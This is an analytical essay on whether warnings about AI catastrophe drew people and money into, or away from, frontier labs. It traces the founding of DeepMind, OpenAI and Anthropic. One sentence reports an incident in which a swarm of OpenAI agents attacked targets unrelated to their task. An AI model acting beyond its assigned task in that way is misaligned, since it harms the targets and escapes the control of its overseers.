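# Does public advocacy about AI catastrophe change who builds frontier systems?

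## The question and what would count as an answer

Since about 2000, a small but growing number of people have argued in public that advanced artificial intelligence could kill humanity or permanently strip it of power. Risk advocacy here means making that argument in books, letters, talks, posts or campaigns. Most advocates wanted the world to take more care, and some wanted nobody to build such systems. Yet several founders and employees of the leading AI companies say these arguments drew them into the industry, while other people have quit or turned down jobs at those companies because of them. It remains unclear which response was larger, and whether either changed who builds the most capable AI.

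### Who counts as a builder

Frontier systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and frontier labs are the companies that train them. Several of these labs are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

Which developers are at the frontier changes with the state of the art. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon not far below (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

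On a strict reading, the frontier labs of late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Looser readings include more companies. Six AI firms signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the executives at the White House meeting came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceX, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) extended the frontier label to start-ups such as Thinking Machines and Inherent.

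Companies just behind the frontier matter as well. Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity. A gap that short is some reason to doubt that one company's absence would have delayed a capability by much. It's not a strong reason, because followers learn from leaders and might trail by much more without them.

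People in AI labs distinguish capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, from safety work, which is meant to keep those systems under control and prevent harm from them, but the two can overlap. For example, safety researchers did much of the early work on training models towards the answers that human raters prefer, and this method helped make chatbots good enough to sell. People in the field call such side effects "capabilities externalities". Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation central to the field, closed a core programme because it had created opportunities to speed up AI and nobody could say whether its overall effect was good or bad. So a person who takes a safety job at a frontier lab has joined a builder, but counting such people doesn't measure how much they add to capabilities.

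### The warnings, 2000 to 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. Its stated mission was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, and Campos and Schiff date its shift towards countering the dangers of AI to 2005. One of the oldest organisations in risk advocacy therefore began by trying to build the technology it later warned about. From 2006, it presented these ideas to technologists and investors at its Singularity Summits.

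In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought concerns about AI catastrophe to a far wider readership. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, brought AI researchers and risk advocates together in Puerto Rico and published an open letter on keeping AI beneficial. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million the same year. Effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good per unit of effort, then became a large source of money and recruits for safety work. By 2023 Open Philanthropy, the foundation at the centre of that effort, had made $330 million in AI-risk grants, according to Campos and Schiff.

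Mass attention came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence ranking AI extinction risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the top AI companies signed it. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That October another public statement called for prohibiting superintelligence, which Fortune (2025) defined as AI able to outperform all of humanity at most cognitive tasks.

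In 2026, warnings came from both outside and inside the frontier companies. Teachers' and actors' unions, Christian groups and campaigns such as Pause AI have endorsed March's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed no lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning that same week. Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) that Paul Christiano, a veteran safety researcher, saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and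 irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for slower progress in capabilities.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) observed that sceptics and academics once led the campaign for a slowdown, but that by the summer of 2026 lab co-founders and chief scientists were increasingly championing it. This shift makes it harder to tell whether advocacy changes who builds frontier systems. In 2005, when the people warning about AI were mostly not the ones building it, one could ask how the warnings affected the builders. By 2026 many of the loudest warnings came from people who had already spent years building AI, so their advocacy may be a result of lab work rather than a cause of it.

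### Four outcomes, four hypotheses

"Who builds" covers who founds frontier labs, who funds them, who joins them and who leaves. Advocacy could affect these four outcomes differently. For example, the same book could persuade a billionaire to fund a lab and a graduate student not to join it.

Attraction means that risk advocacy draws people or money into building frontier systems. Anyone who warns that a machine could outthink humanity is also saying that such a machine is possible, and an ambitious reader can believe the forecast but ignore the warning. A more conscientious reader can accept both and still end up at a lab because of the safer-hands argument that, since someone will build dangerous AI, it is better for careful people to build it first.

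Deterrence means risk advocacy keeps people or money away from frontier labs, or makes them leave. Sorting means advocacy moves people between labs without changing how many people build frontier systems. If advocacy has no effect, the same people and money would have arrived at the same time without it, and the warnings changed only how those people talk about their work.

| Outcome | Attraction predicts | Deterrence predicts | Sorting predicts | No effect predicts |
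|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who founds | Extra labs, or earlier ones, from people who would otherwise have done something else | Capable people decide against starting a lab, and nobody takes their place | Staff of one lab split off to start a more careful one | Labs appear when the technology looks ready |
| Who funds | Money that would not otherwise have gone into AI | Investors refuse or withdraw, and labs raise less | Worried investors favour labs with a careful reputation; the total stays the same | Funding follows expected returns |
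| Who joins | People come from outside the field, often into safety work | Qualified people turn down offers or never apply | Worried recruits cluster in certain labs | Hiring follows pay and progress |
| Who leaves | Worried staff stay, in order to steer from inside | Worried staff leave frontier work altogether | Worried staff move to a rival lab | Departures follow pay, burnout and ordinary quarrels |

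Total staff numbers can't show whether advocacy has no effect or attracts and deters equal numbers of people. If warnings bring five hundred people into the labs and keep five hundred others out, the total stays the same, but the labs employ different people with different beliefs.

Sorting is also easy to mistake for attraction. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Recruits who had other companies to turn down were probably going to work in AI anyway. Although Amodei has a stake in the claim, his account is decent evidence of sorting, but it is hardly any evidence that risk advocacy attracted these recruits to the field.

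Signatures on the July statement point the same way. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Andrew Trask's count, in which 546 of Anthropic's 5,567 employees (9.8%) had signed within the first day, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Worried people may have chosen Anthropic, but employees may equally have grown worried after joining, or found it easy to sign a letter that their chief executive had also signed. The percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn and presumably include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers.

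Spin-offs are hard to classify under this scheme. When worried employees leave one lab and found another, they have only moved, which is sorting. But the new company then raises its own money, hires its own staff and competes. Amodei concedes in the November essay that being ahead "accelerates the field". A departure can therefore count as deterrence on the day it happens, sorting a month later and attraction within a few years, so anyone classifying it has to specify the period.

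### Why motives and head counts don't settle it

A claim about the effect of advocacy is a claim about how what happened differs from the counterfactual, what would have happened without the advocacy. Campos and Schiff explain the idea with a researcher, Alice, who receives a grant. The grant's impact is the difference between how far that line of research got and how far it would have got without Alice, which may be small if ten other teams are working on the same problem. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work if a given person had not. A founder can be right that a book changed their life even if the same systems would exist without it because others would have built them.

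Founders may also misremember their motives, which people usually explain after the fact, when they have reputations to protect. In the November essay, Amodei says he entered AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up medicine, understood the risks soon afterwards, and then faced the "haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all. By this account, worry about risk did not bring him into AI, but it did shape the company he later founded. He may well be right, but he was writing twelve years later, as head of a company that competes partly on its reputation for safety, in an essay that argues for legislation. People who resign similarly have a reason to remember a principled objection more vividly than a bad manager. Emails, pitches and diaries from before a decision therefore deserve more weight than interviews from after it.

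Progress in AI is probably the most serious confounder, because it raises worry and interest at once. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes a night in mid-2023 when early results on reasoning models convinced him and a colleague that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetime. They wondered how to alert people, and they also went on building. In cases like this, concern and lab employment would rise together even without any advocacy. In his September essay, Amodei attributes his change of mind about slowing down to AI's growing ability to build its successors and to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He mentions the 2023 call for a pause only to say that it made little sense at the time.

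Advocacy may still have some influence. Someone who has read Bostrom may see danger in a test result that a colleague sees as a product launch. Progress could trigger the alarm while twenty years of argument determine what people are alarmed about. Separating the two effects would require people who saw the same results but had never encountered the arguments, and probably few of them remain in the field.

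Pay also makes the record harder to interpret. Investment surged after ChatGPT, in the same years that the warnings reached the general public, and Campos and Schiff note that the largest companies could offer extremely high wages. Suppose higher pay doubles the number of people willing to work at a frontier lab and the warnings put off one in ten of them. The pool still grows by 80%, which hides the deterrence. Rising head counts are therefore weak evidence that the warnings attract people or that they fail to deter them.

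There is also no untreated group for comparison. A medical trial withholds the drug from half its patients, but *Superintelligence* was available to everyone in Silicon Valley. A company whose leaders dismissed the warnings is the natural substitute, and Meta partly fits. The *Timeline of AI safety* records dismissive remarks from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2017, and Meta built large models anyway. This shows that a company can enter the race without believing in the danger. But Meta was reacting to rivals, some of whose founders did believe in it, and nobody knows what Meta would have done without those rivals.

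With no experiment available, a persuasive case has to combine several weaker pieces of evidence that support the same conclusion. For a founder or funder, it needs a record from the time showing that the warning came before the decision, and some reason to think nobody else was about to take their place. For staff, it needs evidence of what they would otherwise have done and where those who left went next.

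### Private persuasion and mass publicity

For most of its first fifteen years, advocacy about AI risk spread through mailing lists, blogs, small conferences and dinners, among perhaps a few thousand people who often knew one another. By contrast, Coxon's resignation post passed 150 million views within days, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

Founding a frontier lab takes a handful of people and, at the start, a few willing backers, so one conversation can matter a great deal. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. But an introduction like that brings trust, contacts and a route to money as well as an argument, and a founder who benefited from all of these may sincerely say that the argument was what mattered. The people at such meetings were also unusual, since many had come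 because they already wanted to build AGI.

Almost no one reached by a viral post or a bestselling book could ever found or fund a lab, so such publicity probably affects who builds frontier systems mainly by changing who joins and leaves labs. A student might choose another field, or an engineer's family might start to question the job. The effect on each person is small, but the total could be large. It would show up in surveys and application numbers rather than in memoirs. Mass publicity can also influence voters and legislators, which may change what labs are allowed to do without changing who works in them.

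The evidence on each channel comes from a different period, which limits what it can show. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded between 2010 and 2021, before the warnings had a mass audience, so their founding histories are evidence about private persuasion. Evidence on hiring and resignations since 2023 comes from a period of mass publicity, high pay and very fast progress. Even if a few conversations around 2010 helped to start a lab, it doesn't follow that a bestseller in 2025 drew anyone into one. Likewise, a wave of resignations in 2026 would be weak evidence of how the same arguments affected founders sixteen years earlier.

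## How DeepMind and OpenAI were founded

A new AI lab needs an idea, people to work on it, access to backers, and money. Risk advocacy may have supplied only some of these to DeepMind and OpenAI. The evidence is much better for OpenAI, because many of its founders' emails from 2015 became public after Elon Musk, one of those founders, sued the company in 2024. Most of what outsiders know about DeepMind's founding comes from interviews that its founders and their backers gave a decade or more later.

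### The founders of DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, already wanted to build AI before the Singularity Institute existed. His biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Hassabis became obsessed with the subject in his teens, when no machine could recognise a picture of a cat. He turned down a cheque from a video-game company, worth more than a million of today's dollars, to study computer science at Cambridge. A year after graduating he started a company, Elixir, which tried to build early AI into computer games. A *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine*, says Hassabis sees himself as a pure scientist and hopes to surpass Newton and Einstein. It quotes Mallaby as saying that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". So the idea of building AGI was his own, and it came from curiosity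 and ambition.

Shane Legg brought the worry about catastrophe to DeepMind. In 2009 Legg, then a researcher at University College London, lectured on machines that might subjugate or annihilate humans, and he and Hassabis bonded there. The following year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Legg's warning helped bring him and Hassabis together, though perhaps not because it frightened anyone. Few scientists in 2009 thought AGI was worth discussing. By warning that it might wipe out humanity, Legg showed that he was one of them, and someone who already wanted to build AGI could recognise him as a colleague. A lecture on the benefits of AGI might have had the same effect.

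The risk literature also influenced how Hassabis imagined the project. According to the passages in the *Book review*, he shared the assumption that the safest route was a "singleton", a single group that develops powerful AI without competitors. He pictured elite scientists working in a secluded research centre, something like the Manhattan Project. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that DeepMind's founders believed their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. If they believed this in 2010, they held this safer-hands argument before any rival lab existed. But that account appeared thirteen years later, when the founders had good reason to describe their early motives this way.

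### Thiel's money

Risk advocates' clearest contribution to DeepMind was introducing Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Metz and colleagues report that Eliezer Yudkowsky made the introduction in 2010. Hassabis had prepared for a year and, knowing that Thiel loved chess, planned to use the game to get his attention. In the version Mallaby gave at the Council on Foreign Relations, Hassabis met Thiel at the Singularity conference in San Francisco, talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight, and was invited to pitch at Thiel's house the next day. That account doesn't mention Yudkowsky. The two versions differ on where the chess conversation took place, but in both, Hassabis reached Thiel through the circle around Yudkowsky's institute, which ran the Singularity conferences.

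Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million (roughly $2.25 million). Mallaby says this bought half the company, and that Hassabis had no plan B because nobody else was "crazy enough to invest". If Mallaby is right, an introduction by risk advocates got DeepMind the only large investment it could have found that year. That is hard to check, because nobody knows what other offers DeepMind might have received in 2011. Hassabis had also spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, and might have reached him without the introduction.

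Thiel doesn't seem to have invested out of fear. The *Book review* attributes his comfort with the deal partly to its contrarian nature, and adds that by late 2012 he had given up on investing further because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. An investor who wanted to keep a dangerous technology in careful hands would have had more reason to stay as that technology came closer. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who took up the cause of AI risk, also invested early and is more likely to have had that motive.

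### Musk's stake and the sale to Google

A warning seems to have led Musk directly to invest in DeepMind. About two years after the Thiel deal, Hassabis met him at a conference that Thiel's fund had organised, and then toured the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk explained over lunch that he planned to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow the colonists and destroy them there. Musk was speechless. Soon afterwards he invested in DeepMind to be closer to the creation of the technology, breaking his informal rule against investing in companies he didn't run.

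Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations much the same story but gave Musk a different motive. He said that after a long silence, Musk replied that he wanted to do AI too, which Mallaby attributes to a "will to win" and a wish to be the dominant industrialist of the century. The two accounts agree about the Mars remark, but this isn't strong confirmation because both probably come from the two men at the table. Musk then tried to buy the whole company, which he could have done either because he feared the technology or because he hoped to dominate it.

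Even if Musk acted purely from fear, it was a founder, Hassabis, who frightened him. Hassabis used an argument that risk advocates had developed on a billionaire who could fund his lab. An advocate who wanted nobody to build AGI would have had no reason to ask for money after making the same remark.

The *Book review* says Musk bragged about his stake to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, and that this possibly prompted Google to buy DeepMind. Page had other reasons to be interested. He had seen DeepMind's system play Atari games, and his father had worked on early AI as an academic.

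Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he believed was the best protection against its technology becoming dangerous. He changed his mind as progress in AI brought money into the field and companies competed for researchers. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two of his students auctioned themselves to the big technology companies. DeepMind bid but quickly dropped out, and Google won at $44 million. Metz and colleagues report that Hassabis then decided he had no choice but to sell DeepMind.

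The founders attached two conditions to the sale. The buyer could not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee any AGI. Google agreed and paid about $650 million in early 2014. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout but refused the conditions. Their decision to turn down more money is better evidence of their sincerity than what they say in interviews, but they had other reasons to prefer Google. Mallaby says that Hassabis mentioned augmented reality and 3D printing to Zuckerberg over dinner. Zuckerberg was as excited about those as about AI, so Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg wasn't serious. Hassabis turned down Musk's rival bid because Musk lacked the computing power.

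So fear of catastrophe affected the terms of the sale. It didn't slow the work, because the sale gave DeepMind access to Google's computers and, by Mallaby's estimate, a research budget that grew to nearly a billion dollars a year. The sale also left Musk with a profit and no influence over the lab.

### Altman's proposal

In 2015, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, proposed the lab that became OpenAI. By then both he and Musk had taken public positions on AI risk.

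| Date in 2015 | Event | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|
| January | Musk gives $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for safety research | Public announcement |
| February and March | Altman publishes two blog posts on the dangers of superhuman AI | Blog posts |
| 25 May | Altman suggests a new AI lab to Musk | Email |
| 24 June | Altman sends a plan, and Musk agrees to it | Email |
| July | Musk and Page quarrel at Musk's birthday party | Later interviews and testimony |
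| 14 August | DeepMind's safety board meets at SpaceX | Later interviews |
| A few weeks after the party | Musk and Altman dine with several researchers | Later interviews |
| October and November | Musk and Altman discuss money, control and a name | Emails |
| December | OpenAI incorporates and announces itself | Company filing and press release |

In the first of his blog posts, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In the second, he asked governments to regulate superhuman machine intelligence. Three months later he wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google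 to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would receive start-up-style pay. Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

In this private email, Altman made the full safer-hands argument before either man had committed himself. The email is the best evidence in either lab's history that arguments about catastrophe helped to supply the idea. But it may also have been a sales pitch. Altman was writing to a billionaire who had just paid for AI safety research, and an ambitious person who wanted to build AGI for other reasons would have been wise to open the same way. His blog posts are somewhat better evidence of his sincerity, because he published them before he made the request.

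Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes the trial exhibits, including the plan Altman sent Musk in June. Altman wanted the lab to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". The lab would start with seven to ten people. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

In the same June 2015 email, Altman mentioned a letter calling for regulation of AI. He wanted to start the lab before releasing the letter, because he expected more people to support it then, and he offered to leave Musk's name off. His reasoning may have been sound, since a lab would have given him more standing with governments than a blog did, but it meant that the warning would come from someone who was already competing to build AI.

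In 2023 Altman said that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Neither the May proposal nor the June plan mentions Yudkowsky. He may have influenced Altman earlier, through his writing or through Bostrom, whose book draws on his work, but the emails can't show whether he did.

### The quarrel with Page

Musk traces OpenAI to an argument with Page. According to Metz and colleagues, whose sources include two guests, it took place at Musk's 44th birthday party at a Napa Valley resort in July 2015. After dinner, the two men debated by a fire pit whether AI would elevate humanity or destroy it. Page described a future in which humans merged with machines and many kinds of intelligence competed for resources, and the best won. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life, an insult Musk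 later described as "the last straw".

Musk repeated the story under oath in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that on his first day of testimony he attributed OpenAI's whole origin to the insult. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he told the court that OpenAI exists because "Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'", and that he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and settled on an open-source non-profit. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) called it an "oft-told story".

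The dates don't support Musk's account. In May, Altman had proposed a lab to compete with Google, and Musk had agreed to the plan on 24 June. If the quarrel took place in July, it can't have given anyone the idea. However, Musk and Page may have argued more than once, and Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk places the scene at a birthday party in 2013. A quarrel that year would help explain why Musk tried to keep DeepMind away from Google. But he waited about two years after "the last straw" to start a rival, and did so only when Altman suggested it.

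Accounts also conflict over when the friendship ended. Metz and colleagues say that Musk and Page stopped speaking soon after the party. Musk testified that Page refused to speak to him again after he recruited Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher, to OpenAI. Sutskever did not finally accept until December. If Musk's testimony is right, the friendship ended because of OpenAI, and he reversed the order when he later remembered the lab as a result of the break.

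The quarrel still probably turned Musk from a backer into a founder. In May he was mildly interested, and by November he was offering enormous sums and as much of his time as would be useful. An argument with a friend who controlled DeepMind and seemed relaxed about human extinction could easily have caused that change.

The court never ruled on any of this. After a three-week trial, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted that finding and dismissed the case on 18 May 2026. Musk said he would appeal and complained that the judge and jury had decided only "a calendar technicality", according to PBS. The trial is useful for the history of OpenAI because of its documents and sworn testimony, but each side selected documents that helped its own case.

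### The meeting at SpaceX

The independent board that DeepMind's founders had demanded from Google first met on 14 August 2015. Musk hosted the meeting at SpaceX. Page attended, along with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who would soon pledge money to OpenAI.

Mallaby believes that Musk betrayed his guests. In a passage quoted in the *Book review*, he writes that DeepMind invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and that they used what they heard about its plans to "double-cross" Hassabis. He adds that Musk was still bitter over his failed bid for DeepMind and that, if he couldn't build AI himself, he wanted nobody to. Metz and colleagues instead write that Musk built his own lab because he thought Page's optimism was dead wrong and because he was angry at losing DeepMind. In their account, Musk saw at the meeting how little say he had left.

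The June emails count against Mallaby's version if he means that the meeting gave Musk the idea for a rival, because by 14 August Musk had been committed to Altman's plan for seven weeks. The emails support a different and arguably worse charge, that Musk hosted a confidential discussion of DeepMind's safety plans after agreeing to help start a competitor. It is not known whether he learned anything useful there. In the autumn emails that Field describes, Musk objects to DeepMind's concentration of power, which he could have done without attending the meeting.

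The episode also shows how a safeguard can backfire. DeepMind's founders wanted outside oversight because they took the warnings seriously, and they gave seats to people who shared their concern. At least one of those people believed the responsible course was to build AGI himself. Fear had led Hassabis to hope that a single careful team would develop AGI, but the same fear gave Musk and Altman a reason to create a second team.

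### Recruiting the researchers

The founding dinner took place at the Rosewood hotel in Silicon Valley. Metz and colleagues date it a few weeks after the party, so it could have come before or after the SpaceX meeting. Musk and Altman were there with several AI researchers. The dinner brought people to an idea that already had a likely backer.

Those people came mostly from inside the field. Sutskever was at Google, and others had offers from DeepMind or Facebook. They would almost certainly have worked on AI somewhere, so OpenAI seems to have changed where they worked on it more than whether they did. Musk and Altman also didn't recruit them mainly by talking about extinction. Musk wrote that "the whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract top talent, and in the opening paragraphs they drafted, he and Altman promised to benefit humanity "unencumbered by an obligation to generate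 financial returns". Musk raised concerns about the concentration of power in his draft, but neither man mentioned human extinction. Both wrote about existential danger elsewhere, so they evidently thought that independence and idealism would appeal more to researchers.

Pay also mattered. The first offers were $175,000 a year. On 11 December, the day of the announcement, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers" and asked to raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000. He thought the recruits were "all motivated by the mission", but he wanted to signal that OpenAI would look after them. The founding team got an extra $100,000 each the next day. One of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, according to a later email from Greg Brockman, another co-founder. So at least some of the first staff probably gave up a lot of money for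 the mission, although they may have believed in open research more than in protection from catastrophe.

### Musk's money and his wish for control

The clearest written evidence of fear as a motive concerns Musk's funding of OpenAI. In a November 2015 email to Altman, quoted by Field, Musk promised as much of his time as would be useful, even if that took time away from SpaceX and Tesla. If he believed that AI was potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat", he wrote, then "action should follow belief". He had no obvious reason to exaggerate his fear to Altman, who already agreed with him. He wrote the email weeks before OpenAI launched and more than eight years before the lawsuit.

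In October, Altman suggested starting with a $100 million commitment from Musk. In November, Musk wanted to announce $1 billion, because a smaller figure would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever others didn't. He eventually gave about $38 million, according to PBS.

The same emails also show Musk's rivalry with DeepMind. His first idea for OpenAI's name was Freemind, chosen as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". His fear of AI is hard to separate from his fear of Hassabis and Page. Risk advocacy had mostly warned about machines that escape human control, whoever builds them. Musk worried at least as much about which human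 would be in charge, and a second lab looks like a remedy for that danger.

Musk's behaviour in 2017 suggests that he wanted control for himself. By then OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing, and they discussed creating a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) says that Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive. OpenAI published that account to defend itself against his lawsuit, but the emails broadly support it. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that the lab's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared his fear that Hassabis would create one, so it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. In August Musk had told his money manager to keep withholding his usual quarterly donation of $5 million. He explained in September that he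 didn't want to be a fool who funded other people's start-up for free. He left OpenAI in February 2018.

The 2017 emails show that Musk's support for OpenAI had conditions, and they fit a mixture of fear and ambition better than either alone. If he had wanted only to prevent catastrophe, he might have kept funding a lab that shared his fears. But sincere distrust of anyone else with AGI would also have led him to fight for control in this way.

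### Altman's motives, and the appeal of danger

Altman's colleagues also had trouble understanding his motives. In the same September 2017 email, Brockman and Sutskever told him that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. They had worked with him for nearly two years and had more evidence about his motives than later historians have. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

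Sutskever's emails are mostly about science. He wrote to Musk in February 2016 that nobody could yet build AI because the field lacked key ideas, and in July 2017 that the neural network approach had been right all along and had needed only modern hardware. In the July email he also saw a real chance at "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". That phrase could express a concern for safety, a wish to be present at a great discovery, or quite possibly both.

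Warnings that AGI could end the world may also have made it more attractive to some ambitious people, because they implied that whoever built it would be among the most important people alive. The founders' taste for nuclear comparisons suggests this. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had planned to be tactful about raising the parallel with Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, but the founders raised it themselves. Altman volunteered that he shared Oppenheimer's birthday, and Hassabis was pleased that DeepMind's first office stood near the crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. They told Mallaby these things years later, but Altman had already used the Manhattan Project as his model in the email of May 2015.

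OpenAI's founders received a direct warning in January 2016, when an acquaintance wrote to Musk that publishing AI research openly might increase the danger to the world, and linked to an essay that made the case. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever summarised the concern accurately, writing that if AI improved itself very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help someone unscrupulous. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup," and nobody in the exchange suggested that the lab should stop.

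## Anthropic and later labs founded in the name of safety

OpenAI's founders wanted it to be a careful alternative to DeepMind. Five years later, some of its senior researchers decided that the world needed a careful alternative to OpenAI. Dario Amodei, the vice president of research, left in late 2020 with his sister Daniela and a group of colleagues. Metz and colleagues report that about 15 engineers and scientists founded Anthropic in 2021. They had all been building AI already, but they chose to start another lab rather than stay at OpenAI or leave the field.

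### What the founders had already built

Amodei joined OpenAI from Google in mid-2016. In a November 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he credits Ilya Sutskever with confirming his belief in the scaling hypothesis, the idea that neural networks keep getting more capable as they grow and train on more data. He and several later co-founders of Anthropic then led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that led to ChatGPT.

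In 2019 members of the same group worked out scaling laws, which let a lab predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), these results helped justify the cost of GPT-3. Most of GPT-3's advantage over GPT-2 came from using about 250 times as much computing power.

The group also saw this work as useful for safety, because an AI that could read and write would be easier to train to engage with human values. Karen Hao writes in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of *Empire of AI*, that scaling laws and code generation, like training on human preferences, began as safety projects. If so, worry about AI helped to create OpenAI's most valuable technology before Anthropic existed.

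Amodei told Fridman that a "single digit number of people" had driven the whole field forward by realising that making models bigger would work. He may be exaggerating the importance of his own circle. But if he's right, those people were hard to replace, and powerful AI would have arrived later without them. That would be awkward for Anthropic, whose case for existing assumes that such AI is coming anyway.

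### Effective altruism on Delano Avenue

The founders' closest link to effective altruism was through family. In 2016 Amodei lived in a group house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco with Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and helped create Open Philanthropy. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin describe the household in a 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, which To Vima republished. Karnofsky later sat on OpenAI's board. By January 2026 he had co-written *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its models to have. Several of Anthropic's early funders also came from the movement.

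But spending time with effective altruists didn't determine who left OpenAI. Greg Brockman often visited the house and became interested in the movement's ideas through Karnofsky, yet he stayed at OpenAI. In early 2016, he argued with Amodei and Karnofsky about whether AI developers should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Brockman thought they should. Amodei and Karnofsky thought broadcasting the most bullish predictions might be unwise, and Amodei preferred to tell the government first.

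The same year, Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda on preventing AI accidents. So he was working on AI risk four years before his departure and well before most of the quarrels that preceded it.

### Why they left OpenAI

Metz and colleagues report that Amodei was unhappy about Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI because he thought it was making the lab too commercial. Five people told them that he and other researchers tried to get the board to remove Sam Altman, and left OpenAI after they failed.

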